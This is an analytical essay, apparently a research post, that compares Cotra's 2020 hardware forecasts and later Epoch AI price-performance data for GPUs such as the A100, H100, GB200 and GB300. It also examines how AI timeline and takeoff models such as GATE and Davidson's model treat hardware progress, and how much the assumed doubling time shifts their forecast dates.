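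Some of these factors can already be checked. The transistor factor looks reasonable, because the 4–5% annual fall in cost per transistor estimated from Nvidia's chips would compound to a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 over 20 years. The factor of 6 came from multiplying about 3 for moving data around the chip more efficiently by 2 for using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Hopper brought the 8-bit gain in 2022, and Blackwell added another doubling at 4 bits.

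The last three factors, which together account for 8-fold of the 144-fold gain, have mostly not appeared yet. They depend on progress slowing, which would make chips cheaper to develop and worth keeping for longer. So far Nvidia has kept changing its designs quickly, and the launch prices of its data-centre GPUs have risen. Without these three factors the gain would be 18-fold, a doubling every 4.8 years. That is close to Bergal's slowest rate, so Cotra's forecast was more optimistic than Bergal's 32-bit trend largely because it assumed chips would eventually get cheaper as well as better.

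Cotra called her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of her estimates, and noted that she had not read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts.

### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

The best available measure of the outcome is Epoch AI's series for AI chips, which covers each quarter from 2023 through 2025. Each value is the total computing performance of the chips sold that quarter divided by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sell more therefore count for more, whereas Epoch AI's 2022 study gave every GPU model the same weight.

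Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number. A chip rated at 100 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 200 with 8-bit numbers scores 1,600 either way. This removes most of the artificial gain from switching to shorter number formats.

On this measure, price-performance grew by 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 37% a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years, is just inside the new interval. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years, or 32% a year, is just outside it.

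Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024. The rest of the growth came as spending moved from the H100, Nvidia's main Hopper GPU, to Blackwell, whose share rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. The table compares the main chips, with each value relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| A100, 2023 | 0.63–0.65 |
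| H20 | 0.31–0.32 |
| H100, 2023 | 0.80–0.82 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 |

The values for the last four are from the end of 2025. Some changes in the average had little to do with better hardware. The H100's price-performance rose about 25% over the period because Epoch AI lowered its price estimate for the chip from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 while other prices rose. The H20, a Hopper chip with reduced performance that Nvidia sold in China, lowered the average by 9% in early 2025 and then almost disappeared from sales.

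The 12 quarters contain only one change of GPU generation, so the interval of 36% to 66% probably understates the uncertainty. The series begins with two years of Hopper and ends with the jump when Blackwell arrived, so it leaves out any pause that follows.

### FLOP per dollar for the A100, H100 and GB200

Cotra's level is a forecast of FLOP per dollar over a chip's life:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds in service / price

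The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* collects utilisation figures from published training runs, ranging from 30% on a single V100 in 2019 to 55% on 12,000 GPUs in 2024, with 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 39% for Llama 4. The table below assumes 40% utilisation, four years of constant use and 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. The H100 prices are Epoch AI's. The A100 and GB200 prices follow from Epoch AI's table and the chips' rated speeds, before adjusting for inflation.

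| Chip | Price | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | 312 | 1.3 × 10^18 |
| H100 in 2023 | $30,000 | 989 | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| H100 in 2025 | $26,000 | 989 | 1.9 × 10^18 |
| GB200 | $37,000 | 2,500 | 3.4 × 10^18 |

The A100, which Nvidia was already shipping in May 2020, offered three times as many operations per dollar as Cotra forecast for 2025.

The GB200's lifetime and utilisation are uncertain, but the 2020 forecast is too low even with low estimates of both. Three years of use at 30% utilisation would give 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, almost five times the forecast, and six years at 55% would give 7 × 10^18. Cotra's revised figure of 3.8 × 10^18 is well inside this range.

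### Starting level and growth

Cotra's model uses 2020 dollars, in which a GB200 costs about $30,000 and delivers 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The 2020 forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 10.5, while the 2022 revision was too low by 10%. At a doubling every 2.5 years, the 2020 forecast would not have reached the GB200's level until about 2033.

The error in the 2020 forecast can be split into two parts. A value of 4 × 10^17 in 2025 and a doubling every 2.5 years imply about 10^17 in 2020. The A100 delivered 13 times as much. From the A100 to the GB200, FLOP per inflation-adjusted dollar then rose 3.2-fold, compared with the fourfold rise that Cotra assumed for 2020 to 2025:

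13 × (3.2 / 4) ≈ 10.5

The whole error therefore came from the starting level. Growth was slightly slower than Cotra assumed, which made the final error smaller. The slower growth is partly explained by dates, because the two chips came out about four and a half years apart, and her rate gives a 3.5-fold increase over that time.

Cotra had used the V100, an older Nvidia GPU, at a rental price of about $1 an hour and a utilisation of one third. Her 2022 revision identified three problems with this. The A100 was two to three times as powerful per dollar, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and utilisation had risen to about half. The middle of each range reproduces her revised figure:

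4 × 10^17 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18

Cotra could have corrected the first two in 2020 without any foresight about hardware. A technical adviser had told her about the A100, and she cited it as evidence for a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years, but she kept the V100 as her baseline for the level of price-performance. The third partly reflects real progress in running large clusters.

This also explains why *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on her model, calls her "pretty close" on FLOP per dollar. The retrospective compares annual growth rates, not levels. It identifies the forecast of algorithmic progress as the model's largest error.

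The superforecasters had two more years of data than Cotra had in 2020, but their forecasts also started far too low. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and so predicted future prices worse than those already available. The superforecasters were asked about the retail price of any widely used processor. With the same assumed lifetime and utilisation, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card of 2023 gives about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP per 2021 dollar, so their median for 2024 was about six times too low. It was about three times too low compared with an H100 at its 2024 price of $28,000. Both ratios are approximate because converting the forecasts into FLOP per dollar also required an assumed lifetime.

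Hadshar argues that the difference between retail and bulk prices explains most of the gap between the superforecasters and Cotra's revision. That gap is a factor of 5.4, so a bulk discount of a factor of 2 to 3 accounts for only about half of it on a logarithmic scale.

The low 2024 median also distorts the superforecasters' growth rate, which Hadshar inferred from their medians for 2024 and 2050. A doubling every 4.1 years gives an 81-fold gain between those dates. If the 2024 median had been six times higher and the 2050 median had stayed the same, the implied doubling time would have been about seven years. The superforecasters probably did not mean to predict such slow progress, so the 4.1-year figure is weak evidence of the trend they expected.

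### Growth by number format and period

Epoch AI's 49% depends heavily on how it counts the GB300. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, the same GPU in a different kind of server, at 14,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers. That ratio is about three instead of the usual two, so the GB300 has about 1.6 times as many bit-operations at 4 bits as at 8.

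Epoch AI's figures fit the 4-bit rating, but a developer who trains with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers can't use that speed. On the 8-bit rating, a GB300 offers about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, not 2.33 times, and is worse value than the older GB200. Because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, using the 8-bit rating changes the trend.

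The table shows refits of Epoch AI's quarterly data under different choices, along with two longer comparisons. "Nvidia only" covers the five Nvidia lines that Epoch AI lists separately: A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–25, as published | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Same, GB300 at 8 bits | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Nvidia only, 2023–25 | 48% | 1.8 years |
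| Nvidia only, GB300 at 8 bits | 35% | 2.3 years |
| A100 to GB200, 2020–24, 16-bit | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–25, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–25, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |

Moving the starting date back from 2023 to 2020 matters at least as much as the number format. Hopper was a poor generation for price-performance. In 2023 an H100 offered only about 27% more performance per dollar than an A100, a chip more than two years older. Blackwell then made up much of the shortfall. Epoch AI's series starts after the shortfall, so it includes only the recovery. From the A100 to the GB200, price-performance doubled every 2.7 years. From the A100 to the GB300, it doubled about every 2.4 years, even with full credit for the GB300's 4-bit speed.

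Progress looks faster again over a still longer period. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch, adjusted for inflation, but offers 37 times the performance per dollar. At that rate, performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years for nine years. Using the GB300's 8-bit rating lowers the gain to about 24 times and lengthens the doubling time to 2 years. Much of the gain came from the one-time introduction of matrix units.

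The MIT study by Del Sozzo and colleagues supports the middle of the range. Its 32-bit and 16-bit rates rise to 40% and 50% a year if a program can use sparsity. The study counts each GPU once and does not adjust prices for inflation. Adjusted for average US inflation over the period, its rates without sparsity are about 35% for 32-bit and 44% for 16-bit arithmetic. The best GPU of each year improved two to three percentage points more slowly per dollar than the full set, because its launch price rose by 22.7% a year, compared with 14.8% for the full set.

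Bergal's rates can also be checked roughly. The cheap graphics cards used earlier to score Kurzweil's forecasts, from the Radeon VII of 2019 to the RX 9060 XT of 2025, gained 5.8-fold in 32-bit speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. That is a doubling every 2.5 years, much faster than her 4.4 years. But AMD's newer ratings assume that each unit starts two operations at once, which real programs often can't do. Without that assumption, the doubling time is 4.1 years. Among data-centre chips, standard 32-bit speed per dollar grew more slowly than Bergal's trend, doubling about every six years from the A100 to the GB200, because Nvidia put its effort into matrix units. For 16-bit arithmetic, her doubling time of 1.8 years was too optimistic, since the same two chips show 2.7 years.

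Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time therefore fits the record reasonably well for a developer who trains with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, though it looks somewhat slow on most of the measures. Even if Epoch AI's published figures are right, the slow rate has had little effect so far. From early 2023 to late 2025, it predicts a 2.1-fold gain, and the actual gain was 2.5-fold. At that pace, the error from the rate would take decades to grow as large as the factor-of-13 error in the starting level.

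### Chip prices, system prices and rental

These purchase prices cover only the GPU module, while Cotra's rental price also covered the server, network, building, electricity and the cloud company's profit. Electricity is a small part of the difference. At $1 million per megawatt-year, powering a 1,100 W B300 for four years costs about $4,400, roughly a tenth of the GB300's price of about $42,000. Servers, networks and buildings cost considerably more than electricity.

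If these extras double the cost of a GPU, the GB200 delivers 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP per 2020 dollar. Cotra's 2020 forecast is still five times too low, while her revision becomes 1.8 times too high. The revision is nearly exact only when the cost of the rest of the system is left out.

The extras would not affect the trend if they had stayed in proportion to the price of the chip, but Blackwell racks are more elaborate than earlier servers. If the extras added 50% to the cost of an A100 and 100% to that of a GB200, the gain between the two chips would shrink from 3.2-fold to 2.4-fold, and the doubling time would lengthen from 2.7 to 3.6 years.

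The 2020 forecast does much better for a customer who rents. At Cotra's original utilisation of one third, the hourly price at which her forecast for 2025 is exactly right is

peak FLOP/s × (1/3) × 3,600 / (4 × 10^17)

which gives about $3 for an H100 and $7.50 for a GB200, ignoring inflation. Anyone who paid $3 an hour for an H100 in 2025 got what she had forecast. Much of the tenfold error thus comes from scoring a forecast based on a renter's price against the cost to a large owner. The owner's cost is nevertheless the right one for her purpose, because the largest AI developers run the largest training runs and rarely pay list prices.

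### Google's and Amazon's chips

The TPU v6e and Trainium2 look far better than Nvidia's GPUs in Epoch AI's table mainly because of how Epoch AI prices them. For Nvidia's chips, it uses the price a customer pays, including Nvidia's margin. Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres, so for those it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside customer would have to pay.

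Pricing the GB200 at cost reverses the ranking. If it sold for $6,400, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of making a B200, it would offer about ten times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its market price, compared with 5.9 times for the TPU v6e. The two figures are not fully comparable because the TPU's cost includes the partner's margin.

For a forecast of what Google can afford, however, the relevant price is procurement cost. With the same lifetime and utilisation as before, a TPU v6e gives about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar, more than three times as much as a GB200 and 24 times as much as an H100 rented at $3 an hour. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the 24-fold difference between two users in the same year equals more than 11 years of progress. A timeline model that uses one price for everyone therefore needs to specify whose price it is.

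Counting only the five Nvidia lines lowers the trend's growth rate by just one percentage point, because Google's and Amazon's chips made up a small part of spending throughout. The choice of sellers could matter more as their share grows. If buyers moved from Nvidia's GPUs to chips priced at cost, average price-performance would jump without any improvement in the hardware.

### The price at which Rubin would keep up with the trend

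Epoch AI's series ends before Rubin, and Nvidia has not published the chip's price, but Rubin's specifications can be used to calculate the highest price that would keep it on a given trend. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 at 8 bits and 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits, and it arrived about 1.75 years later. To stay on trend over that period, price-performance has to double if the trend is 49% growth a year, or rise 1.6-fold if the trend is a doubling every 2.5 years.

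| Trend | Highest price, judged at 8 bits | Highest price, judged at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 49% a year | $64,000 | $29,000 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | $80,000 | $36,000 |

At 16 bits, Rubin would have to sell for less than a GB200 to stay on either trend, which is unlikely given the cost of its memory. At 8 bits, Nvidia could raise the price by about 70% and still match the faster trend. The switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training will therefore probably determine whether Rubin counts as a gain or a disappointment, at least until outsiders know what large customers pay for it.

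## What AI timeline models assume about hardware

GPU prices affect AI forecasts mainly through timeline models, which estimate when a developer will be able to afford enough computation to train AI of a given capability. Most of them compare an estimated requirement with

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

The algorithmic gain measures how much less computation a given result takes than it did in some reference year. For example, a developer who spends $1 billion at 4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar gets 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient, that is equivalent to 4 × 10^28 FLOP in the reference year. The forecast date is the first year when the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic gain exceeds the required computation.

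The three factors multiply, so their continuous growth rates add. A doubling every 2.5 years is a continuous rate of 28%, or 32% a year. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, each factor in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model initially grows at a continuous rate of about 28%, for a total of 84%. Once spending reaches 1% of US GDP, its growth drops to 3%, and hardware then supplies almost half of the remaining growth.

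### Fixed trends: Cotra's model and the Direct Approach

Cotra treated how much computation training would require as very uncertain. Epoch AI's summary of her model gives central estimates from 10^28 FLOP, if training takes as much computation as a human brain performs by age 32, to 10^41 FLOP, if it takes as much as evolution has performed since the first neurons. Her best-guess version, however, uses a single curve for the price of computation. FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, then levels off after growing by six orders of magnitude, which *Transformative AI and Compute* describes as half the progress of the previous 60 years.

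Her ceiling is 10^23 FLOP per dollar, six orders of magnitude above her 2020 level of about 10^17. That starting level was too low, which also lowered the ceiling. Counting six orders of magnitude up from the A100 would put the ceiling at about 10^24.

In 2023 Epoch AI published a model based on its Direct Approach, which derives the requirement from the way language models' errors shrink as training compute grows. The model's hardware forecast starts with Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's limit model, in which the fastest GPUs double in speed every 2.7 years and level off at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. It then adds gains from specialisation, such as shorter number formats and better use of memory, up to a factor of 250. The model draws the rate of these gains from a distribution with a median of 26% a year and an 80% range of 10% to 78%. At the median rate, the two sources of growth together double GPU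 speed every 1.4 years until the limits begin to slow growth.

The model fixes the price of a top GPU at $5,000 and estimates how long buyers keep it:

lifetime in years = 1.2 / (annual growth in GPU speed + 0.1)

A GPU lasts three years if speed grows by 30% a year and 12 years if it stops growing. Cotra had counted only a factor of 2 for longer use. With a 12-year lifetime, the ceiling is

(10^14 to 10^15) × 250 × 12 years / $5,000 ≈ 2 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP per dollar

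which is 5 to 50 times lower than Cotra's. The starting level is low too. Epoch AI put it at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, about a quarter of what an H100 offered a large buyer that year.

The equations in the appendix don't match this description. They take the larger of the specialisation gain and 250 instead of the smaller, which would make GPUs 250 times as fast immediately. They also use the ratio between successive years' speeds where the text uses the growth rate, so no GPU would last much longer than a year. Together these differences would put the 2023 level dozens of times above the stated one, so they are probably misprints.

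In both models, hardware improves at a rate that nothing else in the model can change, so a thousandfold rise in AI spending would neither speed up chip research nor cause a chip shortage.

### Davidson's hardware equation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Rapidly growing investment was central to his answer, so he replaced the fixed price curve with one that depends on research:

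gain in FLOP per dollar = (growth factor of cumulative research)^r

Cumulative research is everything the semiconductor industry has spent on R&D so far, adjusted for inflation. The equation has the same form as Wright's law, with research in place of production. Each doubling of cumulative research doubles FLOP per dollar r times.

Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research. All growth rates in his model are continuous.

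| Period | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Growth in cumulative research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

He set r to 5.2, which means that doubling FLOP per dollar takes a 14% increase in cumulative research, because 1.14^5.2 ≈ 2. Each doubling therefore needs 14% more research than the one before, and would take 14% longer if annual spending stayed level. The model also reduces r towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches its physical limit, so returns diminish even faster.

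Davidson next forecast research spending, which was about $70 billion a year and growing at 4–5%. He expected growth to rise to about 17% once governments and companies recognised AI's economic potential, and to stay there until spending reached 3% of world output, or about $2.5 trillion. He based the 17% on loose precedents, such as US defence research from 1950 to 1962 (15%) and Nvidia's R&D from 2016 to 2021 (19%). Multiplying 17% by 5.2 gives growth of 88%, a doubling every nine months.

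Reaching that pace would take more than a decade because it depends on cumulative research spending, most of which comes from past decades. In the table's example, annual spending is 4% of the cumulative total when growth in annual spending jumps from 4% to 17%. The example leaves out physical limits and any contribution from AI.

| Years after the jump | Growth in cumulative research | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | Gain so far | Gain without the jump |
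|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 3.3 years | 1× | 1× |
| 5 | 7.1% | 1.9 years | 4.2× | 2.8× |
| 10 | 10.7% | 1.2 years | 42× | 8× |
| 15 | 13.6% | 1 year | 1,000× | 23× |

Faster spending growth makes little difference to a five-year forecast but multiplies the ten-year gain by five. A sudden jump in annual spending would have a much quicker effect. If it tripled overnight, cumulative spending would grow at 12% instead of 4%, and the growth rate of FLOP per dollar would triple immediately. Davidson worried that leaving out such a jump made his model too conservative.

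*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account of Davidson's model, lists capital, labour and AI compute as inputs to hardware research. As AI becomes able to do more of the work, compute replaces human researchers. The extra research makes compute cheaper, so the same budget can run more AI researchers. The 17% excludes AI researchers' contribution, so hardware could improve faster than in the example.

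The estimate of r is shaky because it treats the whole gain in price-performance as the result of research, though some may have come from production experience or lower profit margins. It also depends on whose research is counted. Nvidia's R&D grew about 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, and using that figure instead of the industry's 5.4% gives an r of only about 2. Research growth of 17% would then raise FLOP per dollar by 34% a year instead of 88%. Davidson thought a narrow measure of research was more relevant over short periods, when companies adapt existing technology to AI, and a broad one over long periods, when they need new technology.

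The equation also predicted that progress would slow during the 2020s, towards a doubling every 3.3 years, unless investment surged. Price-performance doubled every 2.7 years from the A100 to the GB200. This is only weak evidence against the equation, because AI investment did surge during those years.

### Factory delays

In Davidson's model, research lowers the price of compute, while factories limit the number of chips. He treated "dollars spent" as roughly the number of chips and "FLOP per dollar" as the speed of each, and he ignored the price rises that a surge in demand would cause. During a shortage, the model would therefore overstate the FLOP per dollar buyers got.

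Davidson found estimates of two to five years for building a chip factory. If the number of factories could double in that time, chip output would rise between 4-fold and 32-fold in a decade. His central estimate of 22% growth, which also draws on TSMC's revenue and on munitions production in the Second World War, gives a 9-fold rise.

A single developer can avoid this limit for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson thought the largest training run could grow 10- to 1,000-fold this way, at about tenfold every two years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total supply of compute.

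Factory delays can also hold back price-performance, because some research results need a new manufacturing process. If products in the example above always lag two years behind research, the ten-year gain falls from 42-fold to about 23-fold, because research from the last two years, when spending was highest, has not yet reached any product.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, also makes hardware depend on research, but much less strongly. With its default values, the equation is

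growth in H = 0.192 × H^(−0.077) × R^0.14 × L

H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform, and R is annual spending on hardware research. L is the remaining share of the distance to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude, so it starts at 1 and falls to 0. The model begins in 2025 with H at 10^18, based on an H100, and R at $100 billion. This gives growth of 27.5%, or a doubling every 2.5 years. That matches Cotra's rate but doesn't independently confirm it, because the team chose the constant 0.192 to match past growth.

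The team started from Davidson's 5.2 but assumed that research labour grows by a much smaller percentage than spending. Without the ceiling, each doubling of annual spending eventually produces only about 1.8 doublings of H. Ten times as much research spending raises the growth rate only from 27.5% to 38%. After the first tenfold gain in H, spending would have to be about 17 times its original level to restore the original growth rate.

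The ceiling comes from energy use, following a method of Davidson's. The team took about 5 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule as the limit for CMOS chips and assumed that electricity would fall from $0.10 to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour:

5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule × 3.6 × 10^8 joules per dollar ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP per dollar

Rounding this to 10^24 and spreading it over ten years of use gives 10^23 FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware. This seems too high for two reasons. First, it implies that hardware costs no more than the electricity it uses, but four years of electricity for a current GPU costs only about a tenth of the chip's price. Second, the ceiling is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the starting level is for 16-bit. By the team's estimate, a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so a 16-bit ceiling would be about 10^22. Users can choose a ceiling between 10^21 and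 10^25, a range wide enough to cover both problems.

The price-performance ceilings in GATE and the two fixed-trend models differ by a factor of up to 500. If price-performance doubled every 2.5 years from the GB200's level, it would not reach even the lowest ceiling until the late 2040s. GATE's ceiling affects its forecast sooner because it slows growth from the start, with each tenfold gain removing a fifth of the original growth rate.

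GATE handles factory delays through cost. Buying compute quickly costs more per unit, because factories and equipment take time to build. The formula for the average price, relative to a slow expansion, is

((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × g)

where g is the year's purchases as a share of existing compute, a is an adjustment time in years, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. The team considered values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, a world that bought as much compute in a year as it already had would pay 2.3 times the normal price. GATE therefore includes the shortage prices that Davidson left out.

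A better chip design also improves only new purchases, while a better algorithm can speed up chips already installed. This difference matters little when computing capacity is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so at least 70% of it is less than a year old. If growth slowed to 1.25 times a year and few chips were retired, that share would be closer to 20%, and hardware improvements would take years to spread.

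### Models that forecast the stock of compute

Another approach is to forecast how much AI compute will exist, leaving its price implicit. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, bases its estimate on supply-chain bottlenecks and measures total compute in H100-equivalents. It forecasts tenfold growth between March 2025 and December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year.

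Recovering the price trend from such a forecast requires a figure for spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides both for past systems. The speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year and their hardware cost 1.9 times, so

2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.3

and price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years. Performance per chip grew faster, at 1.6 times a year, but hardware cost per chip also rose by nearly 20% a year.

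The AI Futures Project's later model, from December 2025, also takes the growth of compute as an input and leaves out AI's effect on hardware research. The group has since become more cautious about supply. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which follows the group's forthcoming work, annual compute growth falls from 3.4 times historically to 2.2 times today and 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. If compute kept growing 1.25 times a year while price-performance still doubled every 2.5 years, spending on AI chips would have to fall. More likely, the shortage would keep prices up. A forecaster who combined this supply forecast with Cotra's price trend would therefore be making inconsistent assumptions.

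A price forecast works well for a developer that buys a small part of the world's chips, because its purchases hardly affect the price. Epoch AI finds that the top developers still have less than half of AI compute but may take a much larger share within a few years. Growth in their compute would then depend more directly on total chip production, and a forecast of the total stock of chips would be a better guide than a price forecast.

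### The assumptions compared

| Model | What it forecasts | Initial growth | Ceiling | Uncertainty in hardware | Effect of investment or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Price | Doubling every 2.5 years | 10^6 times the 2020 level | One best-guess curve | None |
| Davidson, 2023 | Price and number of chips | Doubling about every 3 years | Physical limit | Distributions | Both speed up research |
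| Direct Approach, 2023 | Price | Doubling about every 1.4 years | 2 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP per dollar | Distribution for specialisation | None |
| GATE, 2025 | Price, with a surcharge for fast growth | Doubling every 2.5 years | 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar | Defaults with wide ranges | Investment directly, AI through economic growth |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Stock | 2.25 times a year | None; ends in 2027 | One path in the scenario | Supply chain limits growth |
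| AI Futures Project, later work | Stock | 2.2 times a year, slowing to 1.25 by 2031 | None given | One path for supply | No AI effect on hardware research |

### Fixed trends against feedback

The main criticism of the fixed-trend models is that they treat hardware progress as unaffected by anything else in the model. That is hard to defend in a forecast where AI transforms the economy, since such a forecast also implies enormous investment in chips. Epoch AI acknowledged this problem in its Direct Approach model and warned that such extrapolations can overstate the chance of very long timelines. Davidson addressed it by making research respond to investment and automation, and GATE added the rising cost of fast expansion.

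These models replaced one uncertain number with several. The GATE team allows its research-productivity constant to vary by three orders of magnitude in either direction, because small changes in the exponents have large effects. Davidson called his own estimates of investment growth and research returns "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Both models describe the causes of hardware progress more realistically than a fixed trend does, but neither has yet been shown to forecast prices more accurately.

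The time horizon is a better basis for choosing between them. Over five years, most of the factories and chip designs that matter already exist or are in development, and Davidson's equation with the surge in research gives a 4.2-fold gain, close to the fourfold gain from Cotra's fixed rate. A supply forecast like Dean's can also use information about specific factories that a general equation leaves out. Over 15 years, Davidson's equation gives a 1,000-fold gain and Cotra's fixed rate gives a 64-fold gain. Using a fixed trend over that period means assuming that investment and automation will have little effect on hardware, and a forecaster should have a reason to believe that.

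## How far the assumed doubling time moves the forecast date

An error in the assumed hardware doubling time can move a timeline model's forecast by a few months or by many years, depending on how fast spending grows and algorithms improve. In a spending boom, cheaper hardware supplies only a small part of the growth in effective compute, so the error has little effect on the date. If spending levels off and algorithms improve slowly, hardware supplies about half of the growth, and the same error can move the date by seven years.

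### The formula

In orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, the growth of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithms. One doubling is 0.301 OOM, so price-performance that doubles every d years adds 0.301/d OOM a year. If developers still need G more OOM of effective compute, then

years to close the gap = G / (0.301/d + s + a)

where s is the yearly growth in spending and a the yearly algorithmic gain, both in OOM. Spending that grows 2.5 times a year, for example, has s = log10(2.5) ≈ 0.40. Davidson's model has a similar structure. According to Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, it calculates the length of AI takeoff as roughly a distance in capabilities divided by an average speed. Davidson simulates the speed, whereas the formula assumes constant rates.

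If hardware supplies a share h of total growth, doubling the assumed doubling time d halves hardware's contribution and multiplies the wait until the forecast date by 1 / (1 − h/2). The wait is 6% longer if h is 12% and 31% longer if h is 47%.

### Worked cases

The table gives the years needed to gain six orders of magnitude under three sets of assumptions. In the boom case, each year spending multiplies by 2.5 and algorithms become three times as efficient. In the slow case, spending grows 3% a year with the economy, and the computation needed for a given result halves every 2.5 years. The middle case combines the slow case's spending with the boom case's algorithms.

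| Hardware doubling time | Boom | Slow spending, fast algorithms | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 5.7 | 9.0 | 19.3 |
| 2.5 years | 6.0 | 9.8 | 23.7 |
| 5 years | 6.4 | 10.9 | 31.0 |
| No improvement | 6.9 | 12.2 | 45.0 |

Lengthening the doubling time from 2.5 to 5 years delays the date by about five months in the boom, 13 months in the middle case and seven years in the slow one. The delay grows quickly across these cases because slower total growth makes the whole wait longer and gives hardware a larger share of the progress.

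The boom column is realistic only for a developer that starts small. Six years of growth at 2.5 times a year multiplies spending by 250, so a developer that now spends $10 billion on a training system would have to spend $2.5 trillion. If spending can instead rise only tenfold, over two and a half years, before slowing to 3% growth a year, the result depends on algorithms. If they keep improving threefold a year, the six OOM take 8.2 years with a hardware doubling time of 2.5 years and 9.1 years with a doubling time of 5 years. If algorithmic progress drops to the slow rate when spending growth does, they take 16 and 21 years. The hardware assumption therefore matters most after spending growth slows, and more so if algorithmic progress slows too.

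### Barnett's slower and less certain hardware

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett thought the price of compute would halve every three to four years or more slowly, instead of the 2.5 years Cotra assumed. He also objected that she used single numbers for hardware, algorithms and spending, so her uncertainty about them did not widen the final range of dates.

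Barnett based his case for slower progress on the previous decade, citing the end of Dennard scaling, the slowdown in the TOP500 list and an estimate that prices had halved every 3.5 years. Cotra had assumed a faster rate because of the older trend and the A100, but Barnett found these reasons weak. He thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

A doubling time of 3.5 years adds less than three months to the wait in the boom case and almost four years in the slow case. So far, price-performance has been closer to Cotra's rate, doubling every 2.7 years from the A100 to the GB200. One reply to Barnett gave a good reason to expect this. The forecast depends on the price of compute for large AI training runs, and specialised chips and shorter number formats can lower that price faster than the price of computing in general.

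His second criticism is stronger. The earlier statistical error formula gave an 80% range of 1.6 to 6 years for the doubling time over a decade. That range alone puts the date anywhere from 19 to 33 years away in the slow case, but only 5.6 to 6.5 years away in the boom.

Barnett concluded that assuming slower hardware progress and accounting properly for uncertainty would together make the forecast later and wider. The same commenter replied that added uncertainty also makes early dates more likely, so it should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. The commenter is right that early dates become more likely, since the range in the slow case runs from five years before the central date to nine years after it. But uncertainty about hardware prices adds little to the probability of a date as early as 2030, because only rapid growth in spending, rapid progress in algorithms, or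 a much lower requirement could bring the date that far forward.

### Does the model rest on Moore's law?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue, by which he meant that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation.

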